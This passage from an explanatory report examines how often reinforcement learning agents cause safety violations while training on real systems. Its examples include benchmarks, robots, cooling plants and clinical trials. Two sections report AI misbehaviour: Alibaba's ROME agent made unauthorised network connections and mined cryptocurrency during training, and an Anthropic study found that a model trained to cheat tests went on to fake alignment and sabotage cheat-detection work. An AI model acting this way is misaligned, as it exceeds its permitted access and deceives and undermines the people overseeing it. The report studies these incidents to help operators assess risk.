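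Plaut and colleagues call the algorithm "not ready for practical usage". It must measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation, and researchers do not yet know how to do that reliably. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from past records could greatly reduce the number of questions the algorithm asks. The company would also need a mentor who is available and paying attention, and the back-up driver in Tempe was not paying attention.

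These results show that an agent can learn without trying every dangerous action itself if someone else supplies the missing knowledge. They don't provide a count of violations for an ordinary algorithm on an ordinary task. The best-known counts come from simulated benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing algorithms.

### How Safety Gym records violations

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark in which a simulated robot moves to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box through a cluttered area. The robot has to stay out of marked danger zones and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. By default, the cost signal is 1 at each step when the robot does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random in every episode so that the robot cannot memorize a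 safe route.

*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, describes a factory robot arm that begins training by flailing at random and could hit anyone working nearby. A test of the finished arm would not count those early movements. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost signal over all of training divided by the number of steps. A company that trains on a live system can multiply this rate by its number of decisions to estimate its violations.

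Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on 18 tasks, using PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost signal, as the baseline. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the adjustable penalty weight described in the opening section, had 24.5 per cent of PPO's cost rate over training and 24 per cent of PPO's final reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at every update, had 65 per cent of PPO's cost rate and 78 per cent of its reward.

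By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian almost met its cost limit, with final policies that exceeded it by less than 3 per cent of PPO's excess. Over the whole run, however, it accumulated costs at about a quarter of PPO's rate. Some of those costs were within the limit, but on a live system each one would have been a violation.

### Scores on Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated the benchmark and added new robots and tasks, including running tasks with a speed limit. It set the cost limit at 25 per episode. The table gives the final policies' average cost per episode on three of its tasks, with the reward in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

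| Task | PPO, which ignores cost | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot moving to goals | 48.2 (26.3) | 37.6 (12.5) | 27.4 (20.5) |
| Car pressing buttons | 398.8 (15.7) | 11.9 (0.1) | 43.7 (1.3) |
| Four-legged "ant" with a speed limit | 943.6 (5,900) | 5.4 (3,222) | 14.1 (3,117) |

The constrained algorithms did well on the speed-limit task, where they cut the cost by more than 98 per cent and kept over half of the reward. On the button task, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit but earned almost no reward. On a task in which a robot dog has to reach goals in a densely cluttered area, all eight constrained algorithms met the limit, but none earned a reward above 0.3, while PPO earned 42. A robot that barely pursues its goals can easily be safe, so a low cost is informative only alongside the reward.

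Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian's costs swung widely around the limit during training, more so than CPO's. They started PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight at 0.001, so the agent began with almost no reason to avoid violations. They write that a higher starting weight makes early exploration safer but may prevent the agent from learning the task.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers use the same tasks and usually the same limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that CPO's final cost was above 25 on five of eight tasks and as high as 33.5. On the simple goal task, *KFCPO* (2025) reports an average cost of 28.05 for CPO, close to the 2023 figure, and 21.46 for its new algorithm. The new algorithm also earned 50 per cent more reward than the best established method that met the limit.

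Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a faster benchmark and trained seven constrained algorithms on it for 500 million steps each. No algorithm was best on all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. The voltage agent, at one decision every five minutes, would need more than 4,700 years to make 500 million decisions.

Some researchers have begun to use stricter limits. *SGPC* (2026) tests algorithms with limits of 5 and 15 as well as 25. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0, which comes closest to the voltage regulations. However, in its comparison, a method can qualify for the best score with a safety probability of only 50 per cent, which no electricity regulator would accept.

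Most of these scores describe policies at the end of training, so they leave out earlier violations. But *SHAPO* (2026) counts every fall of a simulated walking robot while it learns, and *CSPO* examines how quickly an algorithm gets back within the limit after exceeding it. Both are closer to what a company would need to know before training an agent on its own equipment.

### What a limit of 25 allows over a whole run

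A cost limit of 25 sounds small, but it applies to each episode. In *SGPC* an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the runs in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* last 10 million steps. At those lengths:

10,000,000 steps ÷ 1,000 steps per episode = 10,000 episodes

10,000 episodes × 25 = 250,000 units of cost

An agent that exactly met the limit in every episode would therefore accumulate 250,000 units, or 50,000 with the stricter limit of 5. If each unsafe step adds 1 unit, the larger total means that 2.5 per cent of all steps are unsafe. At that rate, the voltage agent would cause about seven violations a day, totalling 36 minutes of unlawful voltage.

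The real total is likely to be higher, because an agent that starts with a small penalty weight has to exceed the limit before the weight rises. Suppose the cost averages 200 per episode for the first 1,000 episodes and 25 for the other 9,000. The total is then 200,000 + 225,000 = 425,000 units, but a report on the final policy would give only its average cost of 25 per episode.

### One million decisions on the voltage network

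Suppose the hypothetical British company lets its agent learn on the live network and the agent needs one million decisions, a tenth of the benchmark run. At 105,120 decisions a year, this would take 9.5 years. The expected cost of violations is

decisions × violation rate × price of a violation

With a violation rate of 1 per cent, the agent causes 10,000 violations, which cost $100 million at the assumed price of $10,000 each. In the earlier example, the agent saved $1 million a year in energy and wear, so the company would need 100 years to recover that cost. The uncertainty about the price matters less here than it did for the trained policy, because even at $2,800 per violation the total is $28 million. At $42,000 it is $420 million.

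| Violation rate during training | Violations in a million decisions | Cost at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent, as a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps allows | 25,000 | $250 million |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | $100 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | $1 million |

At 100 violations a year, the present controller would also cause about 950 in those years, so an agent with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent during training would be only slightly worse. Training on the live network therefore starts to look reasonable at about that rate, which is a tenth of the 1 per cent rate and a twenty-fifth of what the usual benchmark limit allows.

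The company could save time by letting the agent learn on 100 similar local networks at once. The agent would then make a million decisions in about five weeks instead of 9.5 years. At the same violation rate, the company would still have 10,000 violations, but it would have less time to notice a problem and stop.

These totals treat a disaster as an average cost, although it either happens or doesn't. The assumed price includes a 1-in-10,000 chance that a violation leads to a fire or serious injury. If 1 per cent of decisions cause a violation, the chance of such a disaster is one in a million per decision. The probability of at least one disaster in a million decisions is

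1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. The probability is already about 10 per cent in the first year. Over a full benchmark run of 10 million decisions, it would exceed 99.99 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent for the million decisions, the company would need a chance of disaster of no more than about one in 100 million per decision.

The formula assumes that every decision carries the same risk, independent of the others. In practice the risk would probably be higher at the start, when the agent has learned least, and on days of unusual weather. A disaster would probably also end the training, leaving the company with the cost of the accident and no finished policy.

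### Why benchmark rates do not transfer directly to real plants

The 2.5 per cent in the table is not a reliable forecast for an electricity network. Ray and colleagues say the objects in Safety Gym are inspired by safety problems in robotics but do not simulate them exactly. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may transfer poorly to complex safety-critical applications.

Some differences between the benchmarks and a real plant make the benchmark rates overestimate violations. The benchmark tasks are full of obstacles placed to make safety and reward conflict, whereas engineers usually build a plant with safety margins. The benchmark agents also usually start with no knowledge. The voltage company could start its agent from the present controller's settings and forbid changes above a certain size, which might greatly reduce violations.

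Other differences make the rates too low. The simulated robot usually gets accurate readings of its surroundings, while a real voltage sensor can fail or report late. A simulator also contains only the hazards that somebody thought to program. Most importantly, the danger zones in Safety Gym are circles with no physical effect. A robot that enters one receives a cost of 1, continues, and starts the next episode undamaged, so these episodes can't be used to estimate how often a violation would cause a house fire.

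The number of violations also depends on the length of a time step. A robot that stays in a danger zone for ten steps records ten violations, but the same visit would record 20 if each step were half as long. Five minutes of unlawful voltage counts as one violation only because the company chose to have the agent make a decision every five minutes. A violation rate per step therefore means little until somebody converts it into hours of unlawful operation or numbers of affected customers. Counts from real equipment, where they exist, are a better guide.

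If the company started training on the live network, it could estimate its violation rate fairly quickly, though estimating the chance of a fire would take far longer. The agent would make 2,880 decisions in ten days, with about 29 violations at a rate of 1 per cent or about three at 0.1 per cent.

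## Violations recorded when agents trained on real systems

Before training an agent on its own network, a company can estimate likely violations from projects in which an agent learned on real equipment or from real people. Such projects are a minority. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Open Ant* that relatively few studies train an agent directly in the physical world, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved. Live projects with usable records include walking robots, cooling systems for large buildings, health prompts sent to phones, and language-model agents on a company's own servers.

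### Falls and manual resets of walking robots

Robots provide some of the clearest counts of violations because falls are easy to see. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) taught a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kilograms to walk forwards and backwards without any training in simulation. The robot trained on a flat area of 5 by 2 metres, and at the start of each attempt the software selected the direction that would take it back towards the middle. A safety constraint, enforced by a Lagrangian penalty of the kind described in the opening section, limited how far the body could tilt. Learning both directions took about an hour and a half.

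Ha and colleagues counted manual resets, in which a person has to move the robot. Two of the three runs needed none, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier method had needed hundreds in a single run. The team then trained the robot on a soft mattress for 5.5 hours and on doormats with crevices for 4.5 hours. Training on those surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because the training areas were smaller.

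A run without manual resets can still include many falls. The robot could get up and continue without help because it had a hand-designed routine for standing up. Standing up took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking. Ha and colleagues give the number of falls only for simulated training, where the robot fell about 40 times with the safety constraint and more than 100 times without it. A well-chosen fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding the right penalty takes many training runs, and a real robot would fall during each of them.

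*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports how often a real 12.7-kilogram robot fell while learning three tasks. It did not fall in 45 minutes of learning to walk with less energy, or in 29 minutes of learning a "catwalk" gait, with the left and right feet close together. In 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs, it fell fewer than five times. These times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115.

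Two controllers working together produced those low counts. A recovery controller took over from the learning agent whenever the robot leaned too far, sank too low or began to tip too quickly, and kept control until the danger had passed. On the energy-saving task, its share of the steps dropped from 20 per cent to almost nothing as the agent learned. On the balancing task, its share dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent. During the first 4,000 steps of the catwalk task, it acted on 6.8 per cent, or about 270 steps. An operator required to report near misses would therefore have had many to report, even from a training run with no falls.

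A short run without falls also leaves a wide range of possible fall rates. If falls happen independently at a constant rate λ per minute, the chance of seeing none in t minutes is

P(no falls) = e^(−λt)

For the 74 minutes on the two tasks without falls, the chance of seeing no falls drops to 5 per cent when λ is about 0.04 per minute. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a fall every 25 minutes. The real rate was probably much lower by the end of training, when the recovery controller hardly had to act on the energy-saving task, but 74 minutes of data is not enough to guarantee a year without a fall.

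The same recovery method was less successful in longer simulated training with a heavier robot. Over 13,600 attempts per task, the robot fell in 2.5 per cent of attempts at the catwalk, 7.2 per cent at two-leg balancing and 9.5 per cent at pacing, a gait in which the legs on one side move together. Yang and colleagues attribute the high rate for pacing partly to the recovery controller itself, which used a different gait and made the robot wobble when it took over.

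### Wear that no cost signal records

A robot wears out as it explores, even if it never falls. Lupu and colleagues built a small, robust four-legged robot specifically for learning on hardware, with oversized motors and joints that cannot move the legs into each other. They trained it from scratch with two algorithms, running five 80-minute trials of each. The robot usually learned to walk within about an hour.

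One leg broke during a trial, and the team repaired it within ten minutes. A missing screw may have contributed. The paper's captions are inconsistent about which of the two algorithms was running. The power and data cables also caught on the robot's legs several times, and each time somebody had to stop the trial and untangle them. During earlier development, the feet had worn through, and a hip cover, a leg housing and an outer shell had cracked. The team added rubbery "socks" to the feet and made the joints stronger. It also cut the initial period of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

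A cost signal that counted only falls would have been 0 for most of this. The voltage agent could cause similar damage without leaving the legal band, for example by switching a capacitor bank far more often than its manufacturer intended. The reward in the earlier example already includes wear, but only as accurately as the engineers can estimate it, so they would need to inspect the switches during training as well as read the voltage log.

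Wear also changes the system the agent is learning from. Lupu and colleagues found that the feet slowly developed holes and that fine dust from the wooden floor altered the grip. A violation rate measured in the first week of training may therefore be wrong by the tenth week, even if the policy has not changed.

The robot's parts cost only about $2,200 in total, and a fall in a laboratory rarely hurts anyone. The engineers could accept falls and breakages because they had built the robot to survive them. A power company has to work with the boilers its customers already have and cannot make them sturdier before training begins.

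### Two cooling plants

The tests most similar to the voltage example took place in cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane at two sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. During each three-month test, the agent and the existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days so that both would face similar weather. The agent saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

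The agent learned on the live plant throughout. Every day the team retrained a set of ten neural networks on the data collected up to then. The networks predicted the plant's energy use and 24 sensor readings that had to stay within limits. At each decision, the software first generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which obeyed a further 59 limits on the settings themselves. For each upper limit on a sensor reading, it then kept only the combinations for which

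predicted reading + disagreement among the networks ≤ limit

The disagreement is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, so the software required a wider margin where the predictions were less certain. The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5 per cent of decisions it explored instead, choosing at random among promising settings but favouring those whose effect on energy use was uncertain.

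The software could guarantee the limits on settings by refusing to choose a forbidden setting. Luo and colleagues write that it was "impossible to guarantee" limits on future sensor readings, which depend on the weather and on the delayed effects of earlier actions. The agent would respect those limits only if its predictions were right. The building managers tolerated small violations of them, and the project could hardly have gone ahead otherwise. The voltage regulations also limit a reading, the voltage at the customer's supply, so they are the kind of limit that Luo and colleagues could not guarantee.

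In the test whose results Luo and colleagues chart, the agent met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. They do not give the number, size or duration of the violations. Both controllers sometimes broke a limit because the engineers had set it too tightly, and the team then worked with Trane to correct it. The voltage company cannot adjust its limit of 253 volts, because the law sets it.

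Control passed back to the plant's existing controller automatically if the agent violated a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could find no permitted action. Staff on the AI team or at Trane, the equipment company, could also switch the agent off. After any handback, someone at Trane had to turn it on again. The team used some handbacks to find faulty sensor data, but Luo and colleagues do not say how many occurred. That number would have been one of the most useful in the paper for other operators, because it would show how often the agent got into a situation it could not handle.

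### What the cooling tests change in the voltage estimate

The cooling agent needed far fewer decisions than a benchmark agent. In three months of alternate days, it would have made at most about 13,000 decisions at each site, including some 650 exploratory ones. The previous section assumed a million decisions for the voltage agent. With 13,000, live training would take 45 days:

| Violation rate during training | Violations in 13,000 decisions | Cost at $10,000 each |
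|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | $1.3 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 13 | $130,000 |

At a rate of 1 per cent, the company's savings of $1 million a year would cover the cost in about 16 months, instead of the 100 years estimated earlier. The probability that training leads to a fire or serious injury would fall from 63 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

This large improvement came from engineering that made the learning problem much easier. The team spent a long time with cooling experts choosing each network's input measurements. Early networks had predicted energy use from the weather and the load and made almost no use of the settings, so the engineers wrote dozens of tests to check that the predictions changed with each setting in a physically sensible way.

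Luo and colleagues also wrote rules by hand for switching chillers on or off, because each switch committed the plant for at least two hours and leaving that decision out made the networks' task easier to learn. The networks then had to predict only 15 minutes ahead. In the voltage example, the ten unlawful afternoons happened because the agent had filled the batteries by noon, hours before the voltage rose too far. Luo and colleagues handled this kind of slow effect with rules. If the voltage company did the same, the agent would learn the easy part of the job from data, but the company would still depend on its engineers for the part that causes the violations.

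At one plant, a temperature sensor inside the chiller read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the main sensor, which had a limit of 45 degrees. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 degrees, which kept the main reading at 45. This saved energy within the limit, and Luo and colleagues reasonably list it as an improvement. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, however, the same setting would push the main reading to 47 degrees until someone intervened or the next day's training corrected it. Their data show a sudden jump of this kind after a recalibration. An agent that learns on a live plant can come to depend on the plant's faults, so that routine maintenance causes violations.

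Writing down the limits took a long time. The building managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. The team also found that the existing controller sometimes did things the agent's rules forbade. A regulated company may likewise find that its present operation breaks its own written limits, and it is better to find this out before an agent is running.

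### Trials that learn from their participants

Several clinical trials have allowed an agent to learn while it treats people. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, Oralytics, which tried to improve toothbrushing among people at risk of dental disease. From September 2023 to July 2024, the trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each and gave them electric toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day, the agent decided whether to send each patient an encouraging phone message, making about 11,000 decisions in all. Every Sunday, it used data from all participants to update a single policy for everyone.

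The trial could allow exploration because both of the agent's actions, sending a message and not sending one, were acceptable. A badly timed message may annoy someone, and a missing one may leave them less motivated, but neither is likely to injure anyone. The designers also kept the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1 so that researchers could still compare the two actions at the end. An agent that chose drug doses would need much tighter limits on its actions.

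Most of the recorded problems came from the software around the agent. An engineering fault saved the data of seven participants incorrectly and made the data unusable. The unusable data covered 9 per cent of the people in the trial and about 980 decisions. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe two more faults in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. As more people joined, the agent's requests for data exceeded a per-minute limit and came back empty, so it could not assess those patients' situations. On another occasion, the central program did not wait long enough for the agent's answers and sent some participants schedules with no messages. Staff noticed on a dashboard that few participants had any messages planned, and engineers fixed the fault on the next working day.

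### Fallbacks and monitoring in the trials

The *Oralytics* team planned in advance for failures. Each morning the agent produced a schedule for the next 70 days, so that a phone that lost contact still had instructions. For the first day, the agent used current data. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used the latest known brushing record and assumed that the patient had not opened the app. After that, it chose each action with a probability of one half. If the agent failed to produce a schedule, the system chose every action with that same probability. When data arrived damaged, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

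A coin toss is a sensible fallback only where every action is harmless. On the voltage network, a random battery setting could itself cause a violation. The company would do better to follow the cooling plant, where a working controller was ready to take over. It would then have to maintain its old controller, and keep staff who understand it, for as long as the agent runs, and it should budget for this.

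The monitoring system sorted faults into three levels. Red faults harmed participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for instance when people were sent far too many messages. Yellow faults stopped the agent from learning or adapting its choices. Green faults mattered mainly because the analysts had to know about them later. Red and yellow faults triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Staff also checked every day how many messages each participant had received.

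As of spring 2024, with the trial still running, the agent had caused no red faults. That is good evidence that this simple algorithm behaved well, but the figure excludes faults that began elsewhere in the system. The team classed the blank schedules as green because the agent had worked correctly and the analysts could adjust for the error. A patient who didn't receive a message they should have might consider the fault more serious. A regulator would normally hold the operator responsible for the whole service, so a company should count violations by their effect before identifying which component caused them.

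A second trial, *MiWaves*, had more trouble with its computers. It used a similar agent to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 reduce their cannabis use, over 30 days each. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that monitoring in the two trials caught exhausted memory, database delays and failed connections. They believe that critical problems would otherwise have gone unnoticed. According to Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, the *MiWaves* agent and the central program shared one machine, ran short of memory and both crashed, which interrupted the treatment. A bug also made the agent mistake the time of day. The developers corrected it during the study and gave the new version its own number so they could tell which version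 made each decision.

Trial rules normally forbid changes to the treatment once a trial has begun, and the agent the team corrected was part of the treatment. Leaving a known bug in place would have been worse, so the team needed a record good enough to justify the exception. Any regulated operator would face the same conflict.

### Lost records in HeartSteps

Records from agents trained on real systems can be incomplete. The HeartSteps trial used an agent to decide, five times a day, whether to suggest physical activity. In one deployment, recent step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision, so the agent used estimates, which the system overwrote when the true counts arrived. Ghosh and colleagues report that nobody could later reconstruct how the agent had made some of its decisions.

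The true step counts were more accurate than the estimates, but they were the wrong data for an investigation. Suppose the voltage agent loses contact with a sensor, assumes 240 volts and charges or discharges a battery accordingly. An hour later the real reading of 254 volts arrives and replaces the assumed one in the log. The agent then appears to have had the 254-volt reading when it acted, and to have made the violation worse. An investigator could not tell whether the policy or the sensor was at fault, and under European product liability law poor evidence can count against the company.

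Missing records can also lower the count of violations. If 10 per cent of decisions have no reliable data, an operator that reports violations only for the rest may understate the total by more than 10 per cent, because sensors and connections often fail in the same conditions that cause violations. The same problem is possible on a small scale in *Oralytics*, which lost seven participants.

These trials came from the same research group, which published its mistakes in unusual detail. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, explain why learning remains difficult in such work. The agent must not harm or burden people. Someone who gets too many unhelpful messages can delete the app, and the agent then loses its only source of data about that person. Each participant in *Oralytics* provided at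 most 140 decisions, compared with millions in a benchmark run.

### Firewall alarms at Alibaba

Language-model agents can affect real systems during training even when their developers think they have confined them. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba built one such agent, ROME, to write code and use software tools. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a burst of alarms from a company firewall about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining.

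The agent made unauthorised outside connections and mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its training, without being instructed to do either. The team at first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker. But the alarms returned at irregular intervals in several training runs, and the engineers found from the training logs that the alarms coincided with episodes in which the agent had been running code. This happened during training, unlike the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation.

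Nobody had defined these actions as violations in the training objective, so the training algorithm did not record them. Engineers working on the walking robots and the cooling plants had lists of forbidden states and could count how often the agent entered one. With ROME, the first evidence came from a firewall that the company ran for other reasons. A team without one might have finished the training without discovering the violations.

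The mining used computing time, which raised the cost of training, and the team recognized that it also created legal and reputational risks. The report gives no monetary figure for these harms and no total number of incidents. A bank or a hospital could face much higher costs from the same conduct. An unauthorized connection from a server that holds patient records may be a reportable breach even if no data leaves the hospital.

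The team responded by training the model on examples that taught it to avoid such behaviour. This may reduce the problem, but it relies on the same kind of learning that caused the problem. Regulated companies would also want to isolate the training servers, restrict their connections to a short approved list, and keep the alarms under the control of people outside the training team.

### When cheating in training spreads

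The earlier sections covered only the immediate harm a violation does in the world. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, suggests that a violation can also damage the policy that training produces.

The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's training programme, chosen because cheating on them was possible. A typical cheat makes a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to score worse on tests of quite different conduct. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When asked to help with a program for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work in 12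 per cent of cases.

Ordinary safety training afterwards improved the model's answers in conversation, but much of the bad behaviour remained when the model worked on longer tasks with tools. A regulated company that checked the model only through a quick conversation could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone, when it would still affect the work the company wanted the agent to do.

One remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that, without such instructions, the model learns to associate cheating with bad conduct in general. The harm therefore depended on what the model had learned to associate with cheating, which a count of cheats would not have shown.

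The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately supplied knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks on which they would work. It is also weak evidence about the original voltage agent, a small network that only chooses switch positions and so has no other behavior to which cheating could spread. If the company gave the job to a language-model agent, however, it could not assume that the effects of a violation in training ended when the voltage returned to normal. If the agent had been rewarded for the violation, the company would have to consider discarding the policy and paying to train a new one.

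### Many counts and almost no prices

The table brings the cases together. "Exposure" means how long the agent trained or how many people it treated.

| Domain | Exposure | Recorded violations or faults | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a flat floor (Ha and colleagues) | Three runs of about 1.5 hours | Two manual resets; no count of falls | Staff time |
| Same robot on a mattress and doormats | 5.5 and 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 manual resets | Staff time |
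| Robot with a recovery controller (Yang and colleagues) | 102 minutes | No falls in 74 minutes; fewer than five in the other 28 | No figure |
| Robot built for training (Lupu and colleagues) | Five 80-minute trials with each algorithm | One broken leg; several tangled cables | Ten-minute repair; $2,200 for all the robot's parts |
| Cooling plants (Luo and colleagues) | Two three-month tests, on alternate days | Some limits broken, at a rate similar to the old controller's; no count | No figure |
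| *Oralytics* (Trella and colleagues) | 79 people for 70 days each | Unusable data for seven people; blank schedules for some | No figure |
| *MiWaves* (Ghosh and colleagues) | 122 people for 30 days each | Crashes; a time-of-day bug | No figure |
| *HeartSteps* (Ghosh and colleagues) | Five decisions a day per person | Overwritten data behind some decisions | Lost evidence; no figure |
| ROME at Alibaba | Several training runs | A burst of firewall alarms, then more | Wasted computing time; no figure |

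The only dollar amount in the table is the price of a small robot's parts. The table lists no financial losses from a bank, airline, hospital ward or electricity network that trained an agent on its live system. A company in one of these industries therefore has to estimate the cost of a training violation from its consequences, as in the voltage example, and use figures for large losses from automated systems that failed for other reasons, such as Knight Capital's order router.

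One likely reason these violations did little damage is that companies avoid live training where a violation would be serious. The cases in the table come from settings where mistakes could be tolerated: a padded laboratory, a building whose managers accepted small excesses, or a phone message that the patient could ignore. They are a poor guide to what would happen if a company moved the same agent to an intensive care unit.

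Failures are also less likely to be published than successes. Luo and colleagues had energy savings to report, but a company that switches off an agent after one bad week has little to publish and good commercial and legal reasons not to disclose what happened. Even a successful paper can leave out the failures of other methods. Yang and colleagues excluded rival algorithms from their tests on the real robot because those algorithms could not complete ten attempts without a fall. The count therefore omits the falls that would have been most informative about an ordinary algorithm.

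Suppose ten companies train equally risky agents, each with a 20 per cent chance of a serious violation. On average, eight will finish without one. If only those eight publish, readers will see no serious violations, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

Regulators' investigations sometimes make the details of an incident public. Much of what outsiders know about Knight, Uber and Cruise comes from official findings and company filings. But an investigation usually follows a death, a large loss or a complaint. Five minutes at 254 volts on one street would probably lead to none of these, and the next company to consider such an agent could learn about it only if the first company recorded and published it.

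## Training in a simulator or on past records instead

An agent that learns in a simulator, or from records of past decisions, causes no violations on the live system while it learns. The voltage company would avoid the $100 million that 10,000 training violations would cost at the assumed price, but it would have to pay to build and check a simulator, or to collect and clean the records. It would also risk deploying a policy that scores well in the simulator or on old records but does badly on the real network.

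### Building and checking a simulator

A simulator calculates what each action would do. For the voltage network, it would use the weather, the demand, the charge in the batteries and the agent's settings to work out the voltage in every street, then return a reward and a cost signal. If each simulated decision took a hundredth of a second, a million decisions would take less than three hours, compared with 9.5 years on the live network.

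Making the calculated voltages match the real ones accounts for most of the expense. The engineers need to know the length and resistance of each cable, where the solar panels are and how the batteries behave, and an old network's files will probably be wrong about some of these. They can test the simulator by replaying last year's weather and demand and comparing the results with the recorded voltages. But the present controller chose all of last year's settings, so a close match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for the settings this controller never uses, which a learning agent would try.

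Small mismatches in timing can spoil a policy. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent trained in simulation to fly an aircraft at a target. The agent received 40 to 50 measurements a second during training but only 10 to 20 in early flight tests, and the need to match the two rates was one of the project's main lessons. The simulated runs also stopped when the aircraft reached the target. The real aircraft kept flying, and in three of six test runs against a stationary virtual target, it manoeuvred aggressively after passing the target to bring it back into view. The voltage agent could have a similar fault if its simulated episodes ended at midnight, because it would get no reward for leaving the batteries ready for the next morning.

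A comparison between simulation and reality can also look good because it measures the wrong thing. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a drone's position and speed were largely consistent between simulation and flight, but its motor commands differed more. The paper attributes the motor difference to poor estimates of the motors' response time, which engineers could measure on a test bench. Bench measurements do not help with turbulence and sensor errors, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025) describes as unpredictable differences that remain in real flight.

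### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the supply enters a street at 240 volts and, in the simulator, solar power raises it by 12.5 volts at the far end. That makes 252.5 volts, just under the legal limit of 253. If the real cable has 10 per cent more resistance, the rise is about 13.75 volts and a customer there receives about 253.75 volts, which is over the limit.

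This error would not affect a cautious controller that kept the simulated voltage below 250. But the voltage agent is rewarded for using the batteries less, so it learns to use them only as much as it needs to keep the simulated voltage within the limit. If the real voltage exceeded the limit for three hours on 100 sunny days, the agent would cause 3,600 violations a year that the simulator had not shown, at a cost of $36 million.

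Choosing between policies makes the problem worse. Imagine 100 policies that would each cause 100 violations a year on the real network. The simulator's count for each policy is wrong by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the lowest of the 100 counts will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average:

100 − 2.5 × 20 = 50

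The company would pick that policy expecting violations to halve, but it would still have 100 a year. A training algorithm compares far more than 100 variants, so its best score can be even more misleading.

One defence is to vary the simulator during training, which is called domain randomization. For each episode, the engineers might choose a new cable resistance within 20 per cent of their estimate. To stay lawful across the whole range, a policy has to keep a margin, which means using the batteries more heavily and giving up some of the savings. Randomization also covers only the quantities that somebody thought to vary, which probably would not have included the chiller sensor's calibration error at the cooling plant.

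### Fighter agents trained in simulation

The best-known test of simulator training on a dangerous machine took place on the X-62A (VISTA), a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted agents that could dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range and within sight. Three companies and a university laboratory supplied them. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), one agent had already beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020.

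Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned by running "billions" of simulations. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so an agent could have won with turns that would break a real aircraft. The team added such rules before the live flights.

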